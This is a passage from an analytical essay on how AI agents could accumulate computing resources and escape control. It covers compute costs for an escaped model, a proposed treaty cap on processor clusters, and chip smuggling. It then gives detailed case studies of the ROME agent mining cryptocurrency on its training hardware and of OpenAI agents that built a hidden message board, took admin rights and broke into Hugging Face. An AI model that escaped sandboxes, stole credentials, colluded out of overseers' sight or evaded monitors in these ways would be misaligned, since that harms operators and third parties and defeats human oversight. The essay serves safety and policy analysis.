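| 2,000, as Sable has after its escape | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| Rent at $1 per processor per hour | $7,000 | $700,000 | $7 million | $70 million |

The total rent depends only on the number of operations, since using more processors finishes the work sooner. An agent would have to spend about $70 million to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Ngo expected the police to take an interest once it was spending millions. Starting small and growing wouldn't change this much. An agent that started with 160 processors, added 10% a week and used them all for training would reach the threshold after 58 weeks. But its bill would pass $1 million a week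 in week 38, when it had done only about a seventh of the operations. Its suppliers or its bank would then have more than four months to become curious before it reached the legal threshold.

An agent that only wants more copies of itself doesn't have to train anything, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. In training, a computer processes trillions of tokens, and for each one it makes a prediction, measures the error and adjusts the model. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per token for every parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Running the finished model requires only the prediction, which takes about two.

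Most of the difference comes from the amount of text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second all year produces only 1.6 billion tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. The computing power that trained the model could therefore run more than 60,000 copies for a year. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a model of this size and, by Wijk's rough figures, could run about 30 copies at once. Training the model on those chips would take five centuries, but an agent that already had a copy could start running it on them immediately.

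### A cap on the processors themselves

A rule could instead limit how many processors anyone holds in one place. The United States once required companies to report large clusters, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The requirement applied to any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed a far lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Member countries would have to declare every cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s and keep it somewhere that inspectors could monitor. They could not break up a large cluster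 to avoid the limit. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require advance approval for those above 10²².

The draft gives several reasons for choosing 16. It calculates that a cluster of that size would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, which would make a banned training run on undeclared chips impractical. The two-year estimate is shorter than the table's five years because the draft assumes 50% use and a less precise number format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and hardly any hobbyists own that many.

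A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The proposed cap is about 600 times smaller than the smallest clusters they are fairly confident agencies could find. To enforce it, governments would need sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and whistleblowers.

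This limit is much more relevant to an AI that is accumulating resources than the ones in current law, because it counts processors whether or not anyone is training a model on them. The 160 processors in Wijk's estimate would be ten times the limit. But an agent could rent processors in a declared facility like any other customer. Inspectors there would mainly check whether customers were training new models or just running existing ones, and the treaty allows the latter. Copies of an escaped model could pass this check unless someone also asked who was renting the machines. The draft covers part of this problem by warning that governments will need more invasive controls once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run.

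Scher and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that tracking chips and researchers would give governments tools for oppression. They concede the danger but think a company in sole control of a superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Another is that a country could leave the agreement and quickly put its existing chips to use. They accept this risk because the chips are also valuable to people. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement. The objection that matters most here is that efficiency gains could let developers build dangerous models with few processors, and the cap would then fail.

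### Training is getting cheaper

Developers keep finding better training methods, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that continued, the cap would have to shrink from 16 processors to about two within two years to give the same protection. For this reason, the draft also bans much of the research into better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, estimates a faster fall of about sixfold each year.

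In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Some of the models below that figure advanced the state of the art. Outside estimates of the computing power used had generally been too high.

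A company that trained only models like these would not count as a frontier developer in California. Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the state's computing threshold, but California requires incident reports only for models above it and encourages them for the rest. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules.

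Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently. The investor David Sacks objected that the company's draft bill would eventually cover much smaller firms, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right, because cheaper training and bigger budgets will bring more firms above any fixed threshold. But a tenfold cut would make up for only about two years of progress at the lower estimate, and about 15 months at the higher one. Legislators would soon have to choose again between missing capable models and regulating startups.

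*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that Kaplan's disclosure was very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Kaplan had described most of the models, not all of them, so the most capable ones could have used more than 10²⁶.

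The arithmetic partly supports both of them. Even 10²⁵ operations would take 16 processors 50 years, so a cluster below the proposed cap can't train a leading model today. But if the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, then in about five and a half years such a cluster could spend one year training a model to match one that takes 10²⁶ operations now. If the number falls by a factor of six each year, that point would come in about three and a half years. Either trend could break down at such a small scale. An agent that escaped from a leading company might also take some of the company's training methods with it, as Xu and Shulman imagine Alice doing, and then it wouldn't have to wait for them to become public.

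Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed measuring something closer to ability. Companies would set themselves limits based partly on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. Loss reflects improvements in method, which a count of operations misses. But it doesn't cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems. Outsiders would also find loss harder to check than the number of chips in a building, because they would need access to the model, which an escaped agent would be unlikely to give them.

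### What chip smugglers have moved out of sight

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and people have smuggled them in ever since. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of restricted chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) put the 2024 figure at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

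A newer, higher estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's, and would fill 66 clusters of the size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find.

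Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest depends on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a middle value of 25%, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Its separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells, roughly agrees with the first. This is reassuring, although the second estimate borrows heavily from the earlier CNAS model.

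Two cases make up almost 90% of the publicly alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. Prosecutors say the other company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. Experts in *Signals in the Noise* describe a similar signal, in which an agent does far more than its task requires. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public.

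The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China. The discrepancy was found only because someone compared two sets of records, and Bollinger and colleagues found no institution making that kind of comparison for AI.

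Some smaller deals came to light through criminal cases, and others because the people involved talked to reporters. One broker, who calls himself William, described a $120 million order large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia's staff. The visit was meant to help the customer by making sure the expensive equipment was properly installed, and Epoch AI still lists 2,400 of William's chips among those that smugglers diverted. The smallest case on its list involves a college student with six chips.

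Other sellers operated fairly openly. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. The shops could advertise because selling the chips is legal inside China. The trade was public, but American officials had no way to close it down. The threat of punishment in the United States was not much of a deterrent either. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) observes that smuggling American technology into China has rarely led to penalties.

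Investigators often learn about a smuggling scheme too late to stop the shipments, but once they catch a regular smuggler, they can usually trace earlier deals. An AI that gathered hardware over several years could likewise be exposed by its old transactions.

### How far an AI could do the same

The smuggling figures are a total for many separate groups. Each group had to hide only its own share, and most kept operating when one was caught. An AI that wanted a similar number of chips would have to run many operations at once, and evidence from one might lead investigators to the rest. Wijk's network of independent groups would reduce this risk, but the groups would have trouble pooling their processors for anything large.

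The smugglers also had to deceive only American officials and manufacturers. Their Chinese customers knew what they were getting and paid up to twice the normal price for it. This makes smuggling weaker evidence against the proposed treaty than it first appears. China would be one of the treaty's two leading members, and its police could visit the shops that American officials know only from reports, though only if the Chinese government wanted them to. An escaped AI has no country that is glad to receive it, so it would have to find one, as Cortés found the Tlaxcalans, or hide what it was from everyone.

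People also founded companies, signed for deliveries and connected the servers. An AI would need human helpers for all of this, and each of them might later talk to a reporter, as William did. Sable manages with helpers who each know very little, but someone installing 2,000 processors in a warehouse would probably wonder what they were for.

An AI may not need to own any processors, though. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, because American rules generally allow such rentals. Renting would suit an AI too, since it wouldn't have to house or smuggle the chips. But the owner would keep physical control of them and could switch them off as soon as it became suspicious.

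## ROME: an agent that diverted its training computers to mine cryptocurrency

ROME is an experimental agent from a research group affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. During development, it apparently used some of the processors already provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for newly issued coins. Nobody had asked it to. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who built ROME, describe the incident in about a page of *Let It Flow*, a long technical paper mostly about training methods.

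### A small coding agent

ROME has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. Its developers wanted it to write software and do other jobs on a computer by running commands, reading the results and trying again. It was good for its size but not exceptional. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work done through typed commands, it completed about 25% of the tasks, compared with 35% for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

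The team first trained ROME on code and on recordings of stronger models at work, including Claude and a much larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and automatic tests check the result. Each success makes the steps that led to it more likely in future. The agent must be able to run programs to attempt these tasks, and the sandbox is supposed to limit what those programs can reach.

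According to Wang and colleagues, the agent broke those limits by diverting processors from training to mining, which raised the project's costs and exposed the team to legal trouble. They report that it also opened an unauthorised connection from Alibaba Cloud, where the training ran, to an outside computer. The agent's instructions mentioned neither action, and it could have completed its tasks without them.

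### From the alarm to the culprit

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like mining. The team learned of the problem from these alerts rather than from the charts used to track training. They met urgently and at first assumed that somebody had misconfigured the network controls or that an outsider had broken in.

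But the violations kept happening, at irregular intervals and in several training runs. The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs of those episodes, they found the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic.

Alibaba's staff had to work out who was responsible before they could stop the mining, whereas the retailer's accountant knew from the start whose bill was growing. People who suspect an intruder will look for stolen passwords and leave the agent running. An agent that accumulates resources quickly could gain a lot from such a delay, even if it did nothing to cause it. Wang and colleagues don't say how long Alibaba's delay lasted.

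The team could also compare the firewall's alerts with the agent's own logs, an advantage investigators often lack. A similar comparison exposed the discrepancy at Megaspeed. A cloud provider hosting a self-sustaining agent might get the same alerts but would probably have no agent logs to compare them with.

### What the team changed

Afterwards, the researchers went through the logs of their whole dataset and sorted the problems they found into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within limits, and behaviour that people can't reliably interpret or audit. Their definition of the third group includes hiding side objectives and manipulating logs, but they don't report that the agent did either.

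The team then wrote training scenarios in which an ordinary task contained a hidden hazard. In one, an agent editing code might change protected system files because that is the quickest way to finish. The team paired these scenarios with examples of safe behaviour and used them in later training. They also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

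It's hard to tell how well the extra training worked. The team published test results for ROME's ability to use tools, handle general tasks and work with typed commands, but not for how often it broke its limits afterward. They may also have missed some misuse, since they started looking only because of the firewall's alerts, and an agent can misuse a processor without generating unusual traffic.

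### Was the agent after resources?

The researchers posted their paper on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, and the incident got little attention for about two months. Then Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, pointed out the passage on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that neither Alibaba nor Weixun Wang, the paper's lead author, immediately responded to a request for comment.

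Journalists speculated about the agent's motive. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to predictions like Omohundro's about resources. But SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned* suggested that the agent had started mining by chance while trying out whatever its environment allowed.

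Wang and colleagues say only that the behaviours emerged as "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous, because "instrumental" suggests a means to an end and "side effects" suggests something that served no purpose. They don't explain which they meant.

The training method shows how an agent could pick up a useless habit. In the version that the team describes, an attempt earns a reward only if the finished work passes every test. Each step then gets credit according to

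credit = γⁿ × final reward

where γ is a number no greater than 1 and n is the number of steps between that step and the end. If γ is 0.95, a step taken ten steps before a success gets about 60% of the full credit, whether or not it contributed anything. An agent that happened to start mining during a successful attempt would therefore become slightly more likely to do it again. Training has no reason to favour such a step consistently, so this could explain how the habit survived for a while but not where it came from. Live Science suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining.

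Some readers doubt that ROME was responsible. Much of the argument took place in the comments on a LessWrong post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, which claimed the agent had concluded that money would help it with its task. Commenters objected that the paper describes no such reasoning. One also pointed out that the paper reports the incident in its section on preparing training data, which suggests that it happened before ROME's own reinforcement learning began. In that case, one of the stronger models that produced ROME's training examples may have done the mining. But the passage about the incident refers to reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which model was responsible.

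Another commenter quoted a statement on X that they attributed to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious program to find. Monitoring caught this immediately, and nothing left the sandbox. This conflicts with the paper, which describes real mining, repeated outbound traffic and staff who at first suspected an intruder. The statement might describe one of several episodes, or a separate incident.

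A reader of *sfv's shortform*, another LessWrong thread, suggested that the agent had unknowingly installed a malicious software package. The outside connection would have been very useful to a human attacker trying to get into Alibaba Cloud, but an agent already working inside it would have had almost no use for one. Matching the alerts to the agent's actions doesn't rule this out, because installing a package is one of those actions. The team may have seen log entries that do rule it out, such as the agent starting the mining program by name, but they haven't published the logs.

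A staff member at Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, ran the paper through its software, which flagged the account of the incident as AI-written but attributed most of the paper to people. Readers disagreed about how reliable such software is. Researchers often use AI to help them write, so the result hardly shows that the incident was invented. But it is a reason not to infer much from a single word like "instrumental". One commenter argued that anyone who had made the incident up would have publicised it more.

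The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*. An AI wrote the entry from press coverage, so it does not independently confirm the case. The entry's stated reasons for the listing are about other events, including a lawsuit over a chatbot.

The team could probably settle most of these questions by publishing the agent's instructions, its logs and the account that was to receive the coins.

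| Explanation | What the logs would probably show | Where any coins would go |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted money or computing power | Reasoning about how these would help with its task | An account the agent could use |
| The agent repeated a learned pattern | The agent starting the mining program, with no such reasoning | Perhaps an address copied from an example |
| The agent simulated a miner for a security exercise | Instructions to investigate a server | Nowhere |
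| The agent installed malicious software | An ordinary installation, followed by activity the agent didn't choose | The attacker's account |

Only the first two would count as accumulation by the AI, and the second would count even though the agent had no use for what it gathered. The team's description of the logs makes it fairly likely that an agent started the mining itself, but provides much less support for any particular motive.

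### Why a small amount was enough to raise the alarm

Wang and colleagues don't say how many processors the agent diverted, for how long, or whether it earned any coins. It may have diverted very little computing. Eight GPUs mining for ten hours would use only $80 worth at $1 per GPU per hour, which nobody running a large training project would notice on the bill.

The firewall detected mining by the type of traffic, so it didn't need to measure the amount. Cloud companies have good reason to look for mining because criminals often break into other people's servers to do it. Chinese companies have an extra reason, since the government cracked down on mining in 2021. Training a coding agent never requires mining, so even a little of it looks suspicious. The salience threshold for mining was therefore close to zero, because of a system probably designed to catch human thieves.

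An agent could have used far more computing power without setting off the same alarm, as Sable does during its overnight test. Access can also grow in ways that don't resemble a familiar crime, as it did before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems (Axios, *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, 2026). The ROME case is therefore weak evidence of how much an AI could gather less conspicuously. It also doesn't show how often agents divert processors, because researchers can write about only the cases they discover.

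Nothing the team has published shows the agent considering who might be watching. Their statement that the mining "quietly" diverted computing power describes its effect on the project and isn't evidence of a plan to hide. The outside connection could have helped an agent avoid oversight, but engineers also use such connections for routine work. An agent in training normally starts each attempt with no memory of the last one, so it probably didn't know that an alarm had gone off, and the repeated violations don't show that it was ignoring a warning. The best evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid attention is that it chose mining, which is among the first things a cloud company's security staff look for. An agent trying to avoid their attention would probably have found another use for the processors.

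## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: two months of growing access before it was stopped

Alibaba's firewall flagged ROME's mining because cloud companies look for mining. At OpenAI, a much larger group of agents gathered access to computers for about two months in 2026 and eventually broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before the break-in, in late May, late June and early July, but interrupted the agents only once, for about two days.

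### A request for a missing file

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the incident back to agents in training that faced tasks they couldn't complete. Each worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI didn't intend them to communicate. But they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and an agent had written a file there by 20 April. On 12 May, another agent found that its task depended on a protein database file it didn't have, so it left a note there asking whether any other agent had the file. Others came across such notes the next day and began leaving their own.

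A request for a missing file would hardly alarm anyone, but agents could now pass on discoveries that they would normally lose when their runs ended. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help them reach the internet, which OpenAI had blocked for many of these tasks. On the same day, more than six weeks before the break-in, agents in a separate research project used other people's login details to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between the two events.

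Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't describe any action that followed. The leaders who dealt with the next stage in July didn't know that the board existed, so they evidently never heard what the team had seen.

OpenAI meanwhile began training a new model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The company wanted this model to be highly persistent, and its agents could read notes that earlier agents had left. OpenAI later found that during a training run that contributed to the model, agents probed their surroundings for unintended tools more and more often. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which reinforced this behavior. OpenAI probably taught its next model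 to look for a board by leaving the existing one in place.

### An alert that seemed minor

On 26 June, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and exploit security flaws in software. They gained administrator rights over the package service and created administrator accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity inside the research network. The responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

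OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but the nature of the test was probably part of the reason. ROME's mining stood out, whereas hacking is expected in a hacking test, and an agent attacking the wrong computer looks much like one attacking the right one. OpenAI's responders already had a sensible explanation, while the retailer's accountant got one only after asking about the bill.

The on-call staff may also have thought the agents had much less access than they did, since OpenAI reports finding evidence of the administrator access only on 5 July. But the staff knew that agents were communicating across sandboxes that OpenAI had built to keep them apart.

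A pause would have cost little compared with the investigation that followed. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Suppose that pausing the test on 27 June would have cost $100,000 in lost research and prevented any incident. Counting only the computing cost of the investigation, the pause would have been worthwhile if the chance of an incident was above 2.5% at the lower estimate, or about 0.7% at the higher one. The on-call staff didn't have these figures, and nobody had seen an incident like this.

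### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account, among other changes. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within six hours of opening a security incident. They also closed the gaps they knew about and reported a flaw to the company that makes the software. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

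The agents exposed themselves by making too many requests. They might have kept control of the service for longer if they had used it less, since the alert in June hadn't led anyone to take that control away. An agent trying to go unnoticed would have had good reason to limit its traffic.

OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had treated the incident mainly as a security flaw and a broken service. The rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect, and the agents went back to the same kind of test with the same persistence. They regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

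The first time, agents needed two weeks after the first note to reach the internet and more than six weeks to gain administrator rights over the package service. After the restart, they reached the internet in about a day and regained administrator rights in six days. Some of this speed probably came from the newer model, which had trained while the first board was in use. Taking away what an AI has accumulated may therefore delay it very little if it has learned how to get it back.

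### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent posted 14 working logins for Hugging Face accounts to the new board. The next day, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's production servers, which handle its users' data, and they eventually ran commands on 41 of these servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, the company's private network and its internal messaging platform. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack.

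For most of June, the agents' access grew slowly enough for a weekly review to follow it. Nobody could have predicted the jump on 11 July from any gradual trend in the previous weeks, and even a daily review might have come too late.

The attack was also clumsy. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Failures barely slowed the agents, because they could immediately try something else, but each one gave Hugging Face another chance to notice the attack. A Hugging Face employee observed that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it only simulated the result. Whatever the agent's reason, this limited the damage and might also have made the intrusion harder to notice.

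Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses AI to pick out real threats from routine security records, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). It shut the intruders out, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. At that point, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not who had built them.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. OpenAI had turned off such filters in its agents for the test. A safeguard that slows only the defenders gives an accumulating AI more time to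 cross the gap between opposition and sufficiency.

Hugging Face also had a much lower threshold for opposing the agents than OpenAI did. OpenAI had launched them and wanted the results of the test, so it had a reason to tolerate odd behaviour. Hugging Face had no use for the agents, and a single unauthorised command on one of its servers was reason enough to stop them. An AI that expands into other people's systems is therefore likely to provoke opposition after accumulating much less than one that expands inside the company that runs it.

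### How OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

In those hours, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's central store, took full control of one of the machines that ran the package service, and created another administrator account. Some of them ran on a different internal model and had regained administrator rights by using material that earlier agents left behind. An agent can therefore inherit what another has accumulated, even if the two never run at the same time or share a model, and a limit on what each agent may hold would not have accounted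 for this.

In the early hours of 20 July, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. OpenAI's package service also appeared in Hugging Face's records. Each company had been investigating part of the same incident until they compared what they knew.

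OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down every job that used the family of models that included the main attacker. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of that model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, staff found one more version from the same family still running at a low level and shut it down. OpenAI owned the computers and had teams across the company working on it, yet it took nine days to find every running version. Finding copies of an escaped AI on rented machines around the world would be much harder.

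### From noticing to opposing

We can roughly measure the gap between the salience threshold and the opposition threshold by comparing when the agents gained something with when someone at OpenAI saw it and acted.

| What the agents gained | When they gained it | When OpenAI's staff first saw signs of it | When staff first acted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message board | 12 May | About 26 May | 5–6 July, as a side effect of repairs |
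| Internet access | 26 May | About 26 May | 5–6 July |
| Administrator rights over the package service | 26 June | 27 June for related activity, 5 July for the rights themselves | 5 July |
| A new message board and renewed internet access | 8 July | 19 July | 19–20 July |
| Access to Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |

The gap was about 40 days in the first two cases, at most eight days in the third, and only hours by 19 July. This doesn't fit a fixed limit on how much access OpenAI would tolerate. On 5 July, responders investigating a crash in an internal service learned that agents had taken it over, which was far more than the team in May had seen. They took the service offline, but OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. It stopped the model altogether only after learning that its agents had attacked another company.

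Each event also gave OpenAI more information, so it is hard to tell how much it was responding to the harm and how much to what it had learned. The alert of 19 July is a partial exception, since responders began stopping the tests before they knew about any harm to Hugging Face. But they had dealt with the outage two weeks earlier, and the industry was discussing an attack by unknown AI agents. Both may have made them quicker to suspect a serious problem, although OpenAI doesn't say so.

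OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right for 27 June, when staff had the power to stop the agents and knew that the agents were outside their limits. The team that noticed something in May is harder to judge, because OpenAI hasn't explained what authority the team had or whom it told.

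Different groups of people saw the signs in May, June and July, and each judged them without knowing everything the others knew. A steady increase in access could therefore look like a series of small, separate problems, even if the agents did nothing to make it look that way. The agents also had a better shared memory of the previous two months than the people overseeing them, because they had the message board.

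### How much the test conditions explain

OpenAI emphasises that the agents ran under conditions its customers never encounter. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and the agents ran without the usual instructions to stay within bounds or the second model that normally reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production set-up could reduce how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. In early experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

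The tasks made the agents more likely to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join in. Few customers give an agent a hacking task that may be impossible and let it keep trying for days, so the incident is very weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do anything similar.

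But the agents that started the message board weren't taking a hacking test. One was trying to complete a spreadsheet, and another needed a file about proteins. They too lacked some production safeguards, since OpenAI often leaves these out of research and training. This supports OpenAI's point about safeguards, but the agents' tasks suggest that the hacking test only made an existing habit worse.

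A hundredfold reduction would also leave some risk in a large enough group. If it applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would still have taken part. Those seven might never have found one another, and many of the group's discoveries depended on its size. But a single agent found the 14 logins and shared them.

A company's newest models run in its research environment before customers can use them, and some are never released. Bostrom's AI and Sable both begin their growth there. Safeguards that cover only released products do nothing about accumulation at this stage.

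OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors used in its investigation after learning what to look for. If the current system benefited from the same improvements, its performance on this incident exaggerates how well it would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

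An earlier alert wouldn't necessarily have helped, either. The one on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and people decided to let the test continue. OpenAI's other change addresses this more directly by requiring staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the rule had applied on 19 July, and staff had received the alert immediately, they would have had to pause the runs by about 12:35, more than two hours before the agents began reading the company's secrets.

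In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the rule, staff would now have to stop it unless someone could show that it was safe. The rule sets a time limit on how long they may hesitate, but they still have to judge whether an alert is false, and after enough false alarms they might start dismissing alerts too readily. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

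### Opposition beyond the security team

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and product work continued. The company now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, is trained or tested with tools. Agents that had nothing to do with the incident will therefore face closer scrutiny, as Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden weapons programmes would suggest.

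In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of choosing a fixed delay. Axios also noted that several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, and that nothing guaranteed the company would keep waiting long enough. New rules about who can stop a run will help less if the people most inclined to use them have left.

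By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. The signatories said competition prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't sign the petition, but he said the company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

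Euronews (2026) presented the petition as a response to the break-in. The timing supports this, but the passage it quoted was about a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research until people no longer understood or controlled the results. In June, before the attack, Anthropic had also called for a coordinated way to pause development. The incident seems to have strengthened an existing movement, and it gave that movement an example of agents doing something nobody had asked them to do.

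The competition that worried the signatories may also affect decisions about a single run. A company that pauses a test for every odd alert will work more slowly than one that doesn't, so staff who feel this pressure have a reason to interpret an unclear signal as harmless, even if nobody tells them to. OpenAI has published nothing showing that this happened on 27 June.

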